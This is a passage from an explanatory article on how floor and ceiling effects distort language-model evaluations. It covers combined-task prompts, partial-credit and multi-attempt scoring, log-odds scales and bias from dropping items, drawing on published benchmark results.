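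One way to keep the two roles apart is to cross several levels of one task with several levels of the other. *A common source of attention for auditory and visual tracking* does this with people, who tracked sounds or visual patterns at two levels of difficulty, either alone or alongside an easy or hard second task. Without the second task, overall accuracy did not differ between the two kinds of tracking, so neither started with an advantage. Such designs seem to be uncommon, and *Dual-task interference as a function of varying motor and cognitive demands* notes that researchers do not usually vary the difficulty of both tasks at once.

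### Prompts that combine several problems

The simplest way to load a language model is to put several questions into one prompt. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) did this with 34 models and seven benchmarks, and chose the load to suit each benchmark. A prompt held up to 12 questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), up to nine from the harder MATH500, and up to five from the competition problems of AIME24 and AIME25. Every question appeared alone and in each position of the combined prompts, so both conditions covered the same items. The table shows two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The figures for combined prompts are averages over four loads.

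| Benchmark | 7B alone | 7B combined | 32B alone | 32B combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.5% | 89.1% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| MATH500 | 93.0% | 66.8% | 94.6% | 89.0% |
| AIME24 | 54.2% | 16.5% | 72.9% | 52.5% |
| AIME25 | 35.4% | 11.4% | 51.7% | 33.8% |

On MATH500, the two models are 1.6 points apart when problems are asked one at a time and 22 points apart when several are combined in one prompt. Pan and colleagues present combining problems as a way to make saturated benchmarks distinguish between models again. But if the ceiling had only hidden the difference, the gap in log-odds would have stayed the same, and it grew from about 0.3 to 1.4. The combined prompts therefore also measure something else, perhaps how well a model divides its effort between problems. The order reversed among the smallest models: a distilled 1.5B model beat Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct by 83% to 73% on single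 problems and lost by 42% to 54% on combined ones. On the simple success curve, making the same task harder for both models should not reverse their order.

The absence of a loss on GSM8K is fairly informative even for the 32B model, which starts near the ceiling, because a loss of one log-odds unit would have lowered its score from 95.5% to about 89%. A score near the floor has much less room to fall. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 77.6% to 65.8% on MATH500 but only from 3.8% to 3.3% on AIME25, where the same loss in log-odds would have lowered the score by less than two points.

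Choosing the load separately for each benchmark keeps comparisons between models fair, because all of them faced the same prompts. Results can't be compared between benchmarks, though, because a prompt with 12 school problems is a different load from one with five competition problems. Truncated answers, which would hurt long prompts most, don't seem to explain the losses, since raising the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made a negligible difference.

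Batching barely lowers accuracy on simple classification. In *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once* (Wang, Kodner and Rambow, 2025), seven models classified texts with 75.5% accuracy one at a time and 72.3% in batches. The researchers used the same problems in every format and built larger batches by adding to smaller ones, so that only the size changed. When a prompt mixed reasoning problems from different benchmarks, they compared each model's score with the average of its single-problem scores on those benchmarks. This separates the effect of combining problems from the difficulty of the problems themselves.

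Accuracy on the same classification task was 32 points lower when the models had to take one class at a time and list the numbers of all texts in it than when they classified the texts in batches. *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once* (2024) also tested the selection step separately by replacing each text with its correct label, and three of the models then selected the numbers almost perfectly. A task that is at the ceiling on its own can still contribute to a large loss when combined with another, so an evaluator should not drop it only because it is at the ceiling.

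### When the gap between two gaps is the question

Some experiments test whether a second task hurts performance more on one kind of item than on another, and their results are more sensitive to the ceiling. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tested whether a second task makes models rely more on plausibility and less on grammar. The models answered questions about sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender", with addition problems placed between the words. They solved the problems in one condition and ignored them in another, and a third condition had none.

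GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 generally lost accuracy when additions appeared, whether they had to calculate them or ignore them. Without the condition with ignored additions, this loss would have seemed to come from doing two tasks. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini tended to lose accuracy on implausible sentences only when they also had to calculate.

To avoid floor effects, Emura and Sugawara excluded sentence types on which a model scored below 80% when doing the sentence task alone, kinds of addition with more than 40% errors, and individual trials with a wrong sum. They took no such steps against ceiling effects, and o3-mini and o4-mini stayed near 100% in every condition. Dropping trials with wrong sums ensures that the models did both tasks, but it may also select the trials in which the load was lightest.

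In an experiment with people, the 14 participants who passed the screening scored 95% on plausible and 92% on implausible sentences without doing additions, and 82% and 75% while doing them. The gap more than doubled in percentage points, from 2.5 to 6.4. In log-odds, the rounded averages give a gap of about 0.5 without additions and 0.4 with them, so it did not grow. An equal loss in log-odds for both kinds of sentence, starting near the ceiling, could produce the wider percentage-point gap. Emura and Sugawara ran no significance tests on this small group. The results for o3-mini and o4-mini should also be checked in log-odds, because their starting accuracies were even closer to 100%.

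### Tuning the load to each person or model

Psychologists encountered these problems earlier, mostly when comparing young and old people. *Changes in Standing and Walking Performance Under Dual-Task Conditions Across the Lifespan*, a systematic review, lists three difficulties that arise when people start from different levels on a single task. The size of the performance loss depends on whether researchers express it in absolute or relative terms, floors and ceilings can bias the comparison, and the same task is more demanding for some people than for others.

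The choice of scale alone can determine whose score seems to drop more. Suppose one person falls from 90% to 72% and another from 60% to 42%. Both lose 18 points, but the second person loses more relative to the starting score (30% against 20%), while the first loses more in log-odds (1.25 against 0.73).

The review recommends adjusting the tasks to each person. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* defines each participant's level on a task as the highest difficulty at which they were right 80% of the time. Researchers then varied the difficulty of a spatial task from below to above that level while the participant remembered digits. An accuracy of 80% on a task done alone is a sensible starting point when the size of the loss is unknown, because accuracy can fall by 3.6 log-odds units before it drops below 10%, compared with 2.2 from a starting point of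 50%.

*Quantifying resource sharing in working memory* reports all four accuracies after such tuning. The average participant could remember about 6.4 letters and judge about 5.9 digits in six seconds.

| Task | Alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering letters | 88% | 66% |
| Judging digits | 83% | 58% |

All four lie inside the band if random guessing would score close to zero. If each judgement were a choice between two answers, 58% would be near the floor of 50%.

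Tuning does not predetermine the result. Memory clearly suffered in this experiment, but in the earlier one the spatial task did not affect digit recall, even when the spatial task exceeded the person's level. Researchers disagree about how much storing and processing information compete, and *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments run jointly with researchers from three opposing theories. Testing several loads also guards against a conclusion that holds at only one load. *Resource-sharing in multiple-component working memory* used four loads, from one item below each person's level to two above it. It found that accuracy in the spatial task depended both on that task's load and on whether the memory task exceeded the person's capacity.

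*Different measures of working memory decline at different rates across adult ageing* cites a meta-analysis in which adding a second task generally hurt older people's performance more than younger people's, but the difference shrank to about zero in studies that had first adjusted the difficulty to bring everyone to the same baseline. This suggests that unequal starting levels produced much of the apparent effect, though at least one study still found a difference after such an adjustment. Older people may also be doing less work than younger ones after the adjustment, so the result describes the loss relative to each person's own capacity, not the loss on the same task.

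An evaluator who wants to measure performance on a real job may therefore prefer one fixed difficulty. In *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design*, Kim, Chinni and colleagues (2026) had everyone read the same coloured maps, with or without a stream of phone messages to watch. Counterintuitive legends hurt performance more when there were messages to watch. This effect appeared in accuracy and response time when time was unlimited, and in the number of missed responses when the time limit was short. Anyone who fixes the difficulty should therefore record response times and missed responses too, in case accuracy hardly changes.

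Dai and Fan tuned a second task to 60% of what each of two language models could handle alone, then measured how far each model could count while doing it. Tuning can easily go wrong, as it did in two cases. GPT-5.6 Terra did so badly on the second task alone that its calculated load was only one to five coloured regions on a grid, effectively no load, so they excluded it. For three open-weight models, they based the loads on counting ability rather than ability on the second task. When answering immediately, these models solved the grid and row tasks at most 7% of the time, so there was little evidence that they were doing two things at all.

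### Comparing the difficulty each condition can handle

When no single difficulty level suits both conditions, the evaluator can test several levels and find the difficulty at which each condition succeeds half the time. In the arithmetic pilot described earlier, that point was 5.8 steps without the tool and 7.8 with it, a difference of two steps. This method works however large the gap is, because each condition is measured on items near its own 50% point. With 100 items per condition close to those points, the standard error of the difference would be about half a step.

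In Dai and Fan's study, Claude Sonnet 5 could count about 95 items alone and about 63 while following a chain of pointers, which it followed correctly every time. The second task reduced its counting range by about a third, but testing at 50, 75 or 110 items alone would not have shown the size of that reduction. At 50 items, both conditions would score near 100%, and the second task would seem to have no effect. At 110, both would score near zero. At 75, the model would nearly always be right when only counting and nearly always wrong when also following the chain.

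Some of that loss came from the longer prompt. The model counted to about 88 with a control text of matched length whose answer was printed in the prompt. The pointer chain lowered the limit by 28% relative to this control.

Evaluators also need to check performance on the other task. While also working on grids, Claude Sonnet 5 still counted to about 84, roughly as far as with the control texts, but it solved only 65% of the grids, even though the load was well below its measured limit for grids alone. An evaluator who looked only at counting would have concluded that the grids did not affect performance.

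These thresholds can be noisy. In single scans (one pass through increasing lengths), applying a rule to a row of digits seemed to lower the counting limit by 36% in Gemini 3.7 Flash and by 28% in Claude Sonnet 5. Over five scans, the limit was 8% above its value for counting alone in Gemini and 8% below it in Claude, no lower than with the controls. One threshold per condition is therefore not enough to establish a moderate effect.

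An early test also used thresholds to check whether GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, could reason about two problems in parallel without writing anything down. After fine-tuning, the model could alternate additions and multiplications on one number for up to five operations. With two separate numbers, it could do three operations on one and one on the other, and possibly three and two with low accuracy. The total number of operations was about the same, which gave no sign of parallel reasoning. The test covered only one model and a few algorithmic problems, but *Everything Everywhere All at Once* reports that LLMs of various families and sizes can perform several distinct tasks, learned from examples in the prompt, in a single inference call.

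### Which comparisons each remedy preserves

A mixed-difficulty set gives both conditions the same items without separate thresholds. Suppose the conditions are six units apart, too far for any single difficulty level to accommodate. At the best single level, they would score about 5% and 95%. On a set with five equal groups of items, each two units harder than the last, they would score about 21% and 79%, and the evaluator would need only half as many items to measure the gap with the same precision. If the true gap is only one unit, however, the mixed set needs about 2.4 times as many items as a well-chosen single level, because many of its items are too easy or too hard for both conditions. A mixed set is a good choice when a pilot run suggests a large gap or leaves its size very uncertain.

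| Remedy | Comparison it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning each task separately before combining them | Each task alone and combined, for the same person or model | Total load differs between people or models |
| Several rungs, compared at 50% | Difficulty each condition can handle, even with a very large gap | More items, repeated runs and a fitted curve |
| Mixed-difficulty set | Both conditions on identical items | Many items tell little when the gap is small |
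| Different levels for different models | Both conditions within each model | Raw scores no longer rank the models |

An evaluator who wants to test the same tool on strong and weak models can give each model tasks of a different difficulty. Based on the NCRI's predicted accuracies, GPT-5.6 Sol could take chains of two or three steps and GPT-6 Astra chains of six to eight. Each model would do its own chains with and without the tool. To conclude that the tool helps Astra more than Sol, the evaluator would then have to assume that the tool's benefit does not depend on chain length. Testing both models on chains of an intermediate length would partly check this assumption, even if neither model's accuracy is close to 50% on them.

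If one model gets different items in its two conditions, a difference in accuracy could come from either the condition or the items. In the arithmetic pilot, the fitted accuracy was 47% at six steps without the tool and 47% at eight steps with it. An evaluator who compared those two results would find no benefit, although the tool let the model handle two more steps at the same accuracy. If the problems had four steps without the tool and eight with it, the tool would seem to reduce accuracy.

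Testing one condition on both problem sets makes the comparison valid again. With the tool, the model scored 74% on six-step problems and 47% on eight-step problems, so the longer problems were about 1.2 log-odds units harder. Without the tool, it also scored 47% on six-step problems, so the tool's benefit must have been about 1.2 units as well. This again assumes that the extra steps are equally hard with and without the tool.

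Making one condition easier confounds the comparison, but the result can sometimes still hold if the change is known to favour the condition that does worse. In another part of the GPT-3.5 test, the model had to apply a scrambled function repeatedly. With one function on the numbers 1 to 30, it could manage up to six applications, though with falling accuracy. When it had to apply two functions and add their results, it did so poorly that the researchers cut the range to the numbers 1 to 6. The items in the two conditions were no longer comparable, but the smaller range favoured the combined condition, and the model still could not apply both functions twice.

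## Scoring methods that recover differences near 0% and 100%

Sometimes evaluators can't change the tasks, because they are the jobs being evaluated or because earlier results used them, but they can still change the scoring. A finer score gives credit for partial progress when results are near the floor, and a stricter score requires more than one right answer when they are near the ceiling.

### Credit for completed steps

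A model can be at the floor on a long task even if it performs each step well. Suppose a task has 32 steps and an attempt ends at the first failed step. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes only 3% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 19%. On average, the two models complete 8.7 and 15.3 steps. Telling them apart reliably takes about 59 attempts per model if the evaluator scores only whether each attempt was finished, and about 36 if the evaluator counts completed steps. The reduction is modest because the steps within an attempt depend on each other. An evaluator who treated every step as a separate item would greatly overstate the precision.

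UK AISI counts the steps a model completes in "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five, so complete runs alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. The averages alone are not enough to tell whether this six-step gap is more than noise, because that also depends on how much the results varied between attempts.

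In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 had completed 3. The newer version's six completed attempts therefore each scored the maximum of 32 steps. As more attempts reach that maximum, step counts approach their own ceiling, and the number of complete runs becomes the more useful score.

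If a model never reaches a step, a score of zero on that step does not measure its ability there. UK AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", focuses on industrial control systems, but the earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. AISI therefore cautioned that this failure did not necessarily show that the model was weak at attacking control systems. The newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

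*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports both kinds of score for 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Full completion is the share of tasks on which the agent earns full credit. The partial score averages the credit for individual checkpoints, about 27 per task.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
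| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |

The top three models could take several actions at once and the other two only one, so the table compares models with somewhat different tools. Partial credit is most useful for separating models at the bottom of the table. Sonnet 4.6 completed only four more tasks than MiniMax M3 (9 against 5), but its partial score was 19 points higher. Higher up, partial credit may hide a difference. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had nearly the same partial score, although Opus 4.7 completed about six more tasks. The evidence for a real difference is weak, because a six-task lead would be significant in a paired test only if GPT-5.5 completed no task that Opus 4.7 missed.

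Full-completion and partial scores are not comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a partial score of 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0. The nearest equivalent for Opus 4.8 is its partial score of 54.8%, and using its full-completion score of 20.6% instead would greatly exaggerate the improvement. Even the two partial scores come from different releases of the benchmark, and Astra was tested only on the tasks that work offline, which *RSIAgent* (2026) puts at 82 of the 108. No formula converts one kind of score into the other, since a partial score of about 49% has accompanied full-completion scores of both 13% and 18%.

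*Work2Skill* (2026) notes that the original OSWorld's reporting script calls the average partial score the "success rate", which most readers would take to mean full completion. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by reporting both figures, as *Qwen-CUA* (2026) does for its largest model (21.2% full completion and 53.3% partial).

Checkpoints also have to reflect real progress. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route also gets credit. Evaluators can also run an agent that does nothing to find checkpoints that are already satisfied at the start, which raise the floor.

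### The probability of the correct answer

On multiple-choice items, the average probability a model assigns to the correct answer can show improvement that accuracy misses, and measuring it may need no extra runs. A model normally picks the option to which it assigns the highest probability, so its accuracy doesn't change until the right option overtakes all the others. Suppose a hint raises the probability of the right option from 10% to 30%, while a wrong option stays at 40%. The model gets the item wrong both times, but the average probability reflects the improvement.

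This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers. It is also harder to apply to models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning the model wrote in that run.

The Brier score also uses these probabilities. For each item, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), then averages these sums over all items. Lower is better, and a perfect model scores 0. But the score can improve even when the model has learned nothing about the answers. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Both models have 25% accuracy and give the right option an average probability of 25%. *Understanding Emergent Abilities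 of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) also warns that a falling Brier score does not always mean improvement on the task.

### Many attempts at each item

When a model almost always fails, the evaluator can let it try each item many times and count the items it solves at least once. When it almost always succeeds, the evaluator can count only the items it solves every time. If p is the success rate of a single attempt and k is the number of attempts, then

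at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

all successes = p^k

Counting an item as solved if at least one of 50 attempts succeeds turns per-attempt success rates of 1% and 3% into scores of 39% and 78%. Near the ceiling, requiring all 8 attempts to succeed turns 95% and 98% into 66% and 85%. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and all items are equally difficult.

The extra information comes from the extra runs, although the wider gaps make the new scores themselves look much more sensitive. The table shows how many items and runs each condition needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with independent groups and the same approximation as before.

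| Difference | Score | Items per condition | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 3% | One attempt per item | 765 | 765 |
| 1% or 3% | Average of 50 attempts | 16 | 800 |
| 1% or 3% | At least one success in 50 | 22 | 1,100 |
| 95% or 98% | One attempt per item | 585 | 585 |
| 95% or 98% | Average of 8 attempts | 74 | 592 |
| 95% or 98% | All 8 attempts succeed | 79 | 632 |

Running each item several times reduces the number of items needed but not the total number of runs, and a plain average of the attempts is more efficient than either the at-least-one score or the all-successes score. The at-least-one score, which counts an item as solved if any attempt succeeds, is useful when people could try many times in practice and would recognise a success. The all-successes score, which counts an item only if every attempt succeeds, suits systems that must work every time.

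Real items differ in difficulty, which weakens both effects. If a model always solves 1 item in 100 and never solves the others, its score is 1% whether it gets one attempt or 50. If it always fails 5 items in 100 and always solves the rest, its score stays at 95% no matter how many successes the evaluator requires.

On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what software does without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If its attempts had been independent and the tasks equally difficult, it would have solved about 96% within four. Many tasks must therefore have been almost out of its reach, or its attempts must have tended to fail in the same way. Allowing four attempts also raised the score of GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model, from 88.0% to 99.2%, close to the ceiling.

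### Stricter scores near the ceiling

Another way to make a score stricter is to ask the same question in different words and require a right answer each time. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with questions about people standing in a line. The model reads statements, in scrambled order, about who is directly in front of whom, and then says whether one person is in front of another. The second version of each question has the same answer but rewords some of the statements, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles them again.

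The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 2,048 people in the line and 200 pairs of questions. The last column can be calculated from the others, because the share of pairs with two right answers equals the average accuracy minus half the share of pairs with different answers.

| Reasoning effort | Right on original wording | Right on equivalent wording | Same answer to both | Right on both |
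|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 47.5% |
| Low | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Medium | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% | 57.5% |
| High | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% | 63.0% |

At high effort, the model scored 94.0% on the original wording but gave the same answer to both wordings only 67.0% of the time. That 67.0% includes pairs with two wrong answers, about 4% of the total, so a stricter score that counts only pairs with two correct answers is 63.0%. Agreement alone is a poor substitute for correctness, because a model that always said yes would score 100% on agreement. Agreement was highest at low effort, where accuracy was closest to the 50% expected from guessing.

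The stricter score brought scores below the ceiling but did not make the two highest effort levels easier to tell apart. The gap between medium and high effort was 9 points on the original wording and 5.5 points when both answers had to be right. Most of the drop from 94.0% to 63.0% came from the second wording being harder. The model got 65.0% right on that wording, so it could not get more than 65.0% right on both. On lines of 4 to 1,024 people, high effort stayed near the ceiling on both measures, with 99.9% accuracy on the original wording and 99.4% agreement.

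Some inconsistency also comes from ordinary randomness. When Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-4.1 the same prompts again, it repeated its answer 96.4% of the time. When they reworded and reshuffled all the statements, agreement fell to 79.7%. Without the repeat test, an evaluator would attribute all of the disagreement to the wording.

An evaluator can also limit the model's resources. UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in a suite of short cybersecurity tasks, because success rates without the limit are too high to estimate the length of task a model can handle. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time and Mythos Preview solved all six. Recent models benefit most from extra tokens, so a tight limit may understate their lead.

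### The dispute over sudden jumps

The choice of score was central to a dispute about how abilities appear as language models grow. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger models have. Performance stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then rises well above chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring creates these jumps.

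Suppose an answer has L tokens and counts as right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. The table shows values for L = 5.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a fully right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.1% |
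| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one at each step, but the share of fully correct answers stays near the floor and then rises sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether all-or-nothing scoring could explain apparent jumps in ability as models grow. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, the jumps became steady improvements. With more test items, the smallest models did better than chance even under all-or-nothing scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps occurred with two measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. The researchers also produced jumps in image models by choosing a suitable measure.

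Tokens are not really independent, and assuming independence can fail completely on long tasks. If Opus 4.8 had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would almost never have completed an OSWorld 2.0 task, yet it completed 20.6% of them. Its successes were concentrated in certain tasks, so an evaluator can't calculate the full completion rate from the partial score by assuming independence.

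The main reply came from Du and colleagues, who trained more than 30 models and compared each model's performance on 12 datasets with its pre-training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. On eight datasets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss dropped to about 2.2. Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and a similar Chinese test using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, and the turning point remained under both measures.

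The multiple-choice format probably does not explain this result. Performance on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, and Du and colleagues suspect that the two differ because of how hard their questions are. The result shows that a weak model can remain at the floor even with a finer score. But performance rose gradually after the turning point, so the result is stronger evidence for a threshold than for a sudden jump.

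Later work has narrowed the disagreement but not settled it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues argued that abilities become more predictable under continuous measures, but did not reject all-or-nothing ones. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps while other discontinuities remain. For example, results from training runs that differ only in random seed can fall into two separate groups. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores and uses continuous measurements inside the models, but still reports abrupt changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of new abilities as contested.

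For small or early models, more items or a continuous score may reveal progress that accuracy hides, as with GPT-3's arithmetic. But if the probability of the correct answer is also at chance, as it was for the weaker models on MMLU, changing the score is unlikely to help.

### Whether a finer score measures the same ability

The main objection to all these methods is that the new score may measure something other than the ability in question. In multiplication, for example, the last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. A model that has learned only this rule gets one digit of 47 × 86 = 4,042 right. If a tool helped a model get only the last digit right, a score that gives credit for each correct digit would rise, although the model still couldn't multiply.

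The results from OSWorld 2.0 partly support the objection. In four test set-ups with Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, partial scores ranged only from 48.9% to 49.5%, while full completion ranged from 13.0% to 18.5%. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents often lose track of constraints or fail to check their work, and one such mistake can prevent full completion while losing the agent only a few checkpoints. The two scores do agree on larger differences, with all four set-ups well ahead of Sonnet 4.6 on both, and Sonnet 4.6 ahead of MiniMax M3. The partial score is therefore a reasonable guide to large differences in the ability to finish tasks but a poor guide to small ones.

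An evaluator can check a finer score on easier tasks or stronger models, where full success is also measurable. If a tool raises the finer score there without raising the rate of full success, the finer score is a poor substitute. The evaluator can also look at which steps or digits improved, because gains spread across a whole task are more convincing than gains in a few easy checkpoints.

The evaluator should choose the score before seeing the results, because with five independent scores and no real effect, there is a 23% chance that at least one shows a difference at the 5% level. The claim should also match the score. If a tool raises the average from 16 steps to 22 but the model never finishes, the evaluator can report that the tool helps the model get further, but not that it helps the model complete the task.

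## What can be concluded when scores stay at the floor or ceiling

Evaluators sometimes have to interpret scores near the floor or ceiling because they can no longer change the tasks or the scoring. They can then easily misjudge how the gains on two tasks compare. Suppose a tool raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 73% on one task and from 95% to 98% on another. The first gain is more than seven times as large in percentage points, but each is about one log-odds unit, so the tool may help equally with both tasks.

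### Which contrasts survive a change of scale

When a tool has a different effect on two tasks, statisticians say that tool and task interact. *On interpretation of interactions*, by the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus (1978), showed that many interactions appear or disappear with the choice of scale. In his example, people study under one of two conditions and recall the material after 5 or 20 seconds. Accuracy falls further in the second condition, but this doesn't establish that forgetting is faster there, because the researcher doesn't know how the quality of the stored information translates into accuracy. Loftus draws four possible curves relating the two. Under two of them, forgetting is faster in the second condition. Under another it is equally fast in both, and under the last it is slower in the second. Under all four, memory is better in the first condition and fades with time.

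If the researcher knows only that the curve rises, they can conclude that there is an interaction only when an order reverses. The next table shows an example with a tool, two tasks and invented scores.

| Pattern | Task A, without and with the tool | Task B, without and with the tool | Survives any change of scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects in opposite directions | 50% → 60% | 80% → 70% | Yes |
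| One change encloses the other | 40% → 95% | 60% → 80% | Yes |
| Changes overlap | 50% → 80% | 70% → 90% | No |
| Changes lie apart | 50% → 73% | 95% → 98% | No |

In the second row, the model scores lower on task A than on task B without the tool and higher with it. The step from 40% to 95% on task A contains the whole step from 60% to 80% on task B, so it is larger on every scale. This holds only if the same curve applies to both tasks, so an evaluator should correct for chance first if only one of them allows guessing. Loftus also assumes that none of the true probabilities is exactly 0 or 1. A score of 100% in both conditions, as on the look-up task with filler tokens, is therefore no evidence that the effect differs between tasks.

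Knowing the shape of the curve helps a little. An S-shaped curve flattens as it rises above 50%, so if all the scores are in that range, equal gains in percentage points mean a larger underlying effect on the task closer to the ceiling. On the log-odds scale, for example, a rise from 90% to 95% is 0.75 units, while a rise from 60% to 65% is 0.21.

With three tools and three tasks, the data can sometimes rule out equal effects even if no order reverses. The scores below come from an abstract example by Loftus, with tool and task labels added.

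| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool X | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Tool Y | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Tool Z | 10% | 35% | 55% |

On a scale where the differences between tools are the same on every task, each score is the tool's strength plus the task's easiness. Tool X on task 2 beats tool Y on task 3 (70% against 65%), and tool Y on task 1 beats tool Z on task 2 (45% against 35%). If such a scale existed for these scores, adding the two comparisons would cancel tool Y and task 2, and tool X on task 1 would have to beat tool Z on task 3. But tool X scores 50% on task 1 and tool Z scores 55% on task 3, so no such scale exists. One would exist if tool Z had scored 40% on task 3. An evaluator would need enough items to be sure that a 5-point gap is not noise.

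Choosing the log-odds scale means assuming a logistic curve, and some assumption of this kind is needed even when scores are far from the floor and ceiling. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call floor and ceiling effects a symptom of a deeper problem, the unknown relation between a score and the process behind it. They illustrate it with response times, which have no ceiling nearby. In a widely used model of quick decisions, slowing from 300 to 350 milliseconds reflects a much larger change in the quality of the evidence a person gathers than slowing from 600 to 650.

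The choice of scale can reverse a practical recommendation. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan simulate a company with 10,000 employees that tests whether mentoring stops people from quitting. Mentoring lowers the share who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers.

| Scale | Reduction, remote workers | Reduction, on-site workers |
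|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 3.4 | 13.9 |
| Share of the original quitting rate | 76% | 30% |
| Log-odds units | 1.46 | 0.59 |

Psychologists usually interpret the log-odds, while sociologists and economists generally prefer probabilities. Rohrer and Arslan argue that the choice should depend on the decision being made, and they recommend reporting several scales if more than one is defensible. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should compare probabilities, and therefore mentor on-site workers. By the same logic, an evaluator who wants to know how many more tasks a tool will complete needs percentage points. An evaluator who wants to know whether the tool adds the same ability on easy and hard tasks needs log-odds or a similar scale, and should state that choice.

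### Dropping items after seeing the results

Dropping items with success rates of 0% or 100% biases a comparison between conditions if the same results are used both to choose which items to drop and to compare the conditions on the rest. The direction of the bias depends on the rule for dropping items.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each item, with or without a tool. The evaluator runs every item eight times without the tool and drops those with eight successes as too easy. This removes 43% of the items by chance. Recorded accuracy without the tool on the remaining items is 82%, because each of them had at least one failure. Accuracy with the tool is still 90%, so the useless tool seems to add nearly 8 points, or 0.65 log-odds units. Near the floor, dropping items with eight failures would make a useless tool look harmful.

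Excluding items based on the results with the tool can hide a real benefit. If the tool raises a model's score from 50% to 100% on some items, an evaluator who drops every item at 100% discards the best evidence that the tool helps.

Rules for dropping items that treat both conditions alike can exaggerate a difference, though they don't create one from nothing. Suppose a model tries each of 200 items once with a tool and once without it. It solves 100 in both conditions, 60 in neither, 30 only with the tool and 10 only without it, so its accuracy is 65% with the tool and 55% without. Dropping the 160 items with equal results changes these scores to 75% and 25%, which widens the gap from 10 points to 50. The result of the paired test stays the same, because it uses only the 40 items whose results differ. If the tool adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every item, the proper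 estimate of that amount is ln(30/10), or 1.1. The scores on the reduced set give 2.2, exactly twice as much.

The remedy is to select items using separate data from the data used to measure accuracy. In the example with the useless tool, the evaluator could run each item 16 times without the tool, choose items based on the first eight runs and measure accuracy on the other eight. The chosen items would then score 90%, which is the correct figure. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results uses every run. The evaluator can also select items without extra runs by using a pilot or the results of another model of similar ability. The evaluator should still report the result for the full set, because accuracy on the selected items describes only those items.

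### Checking whether a ceiling produced an effect

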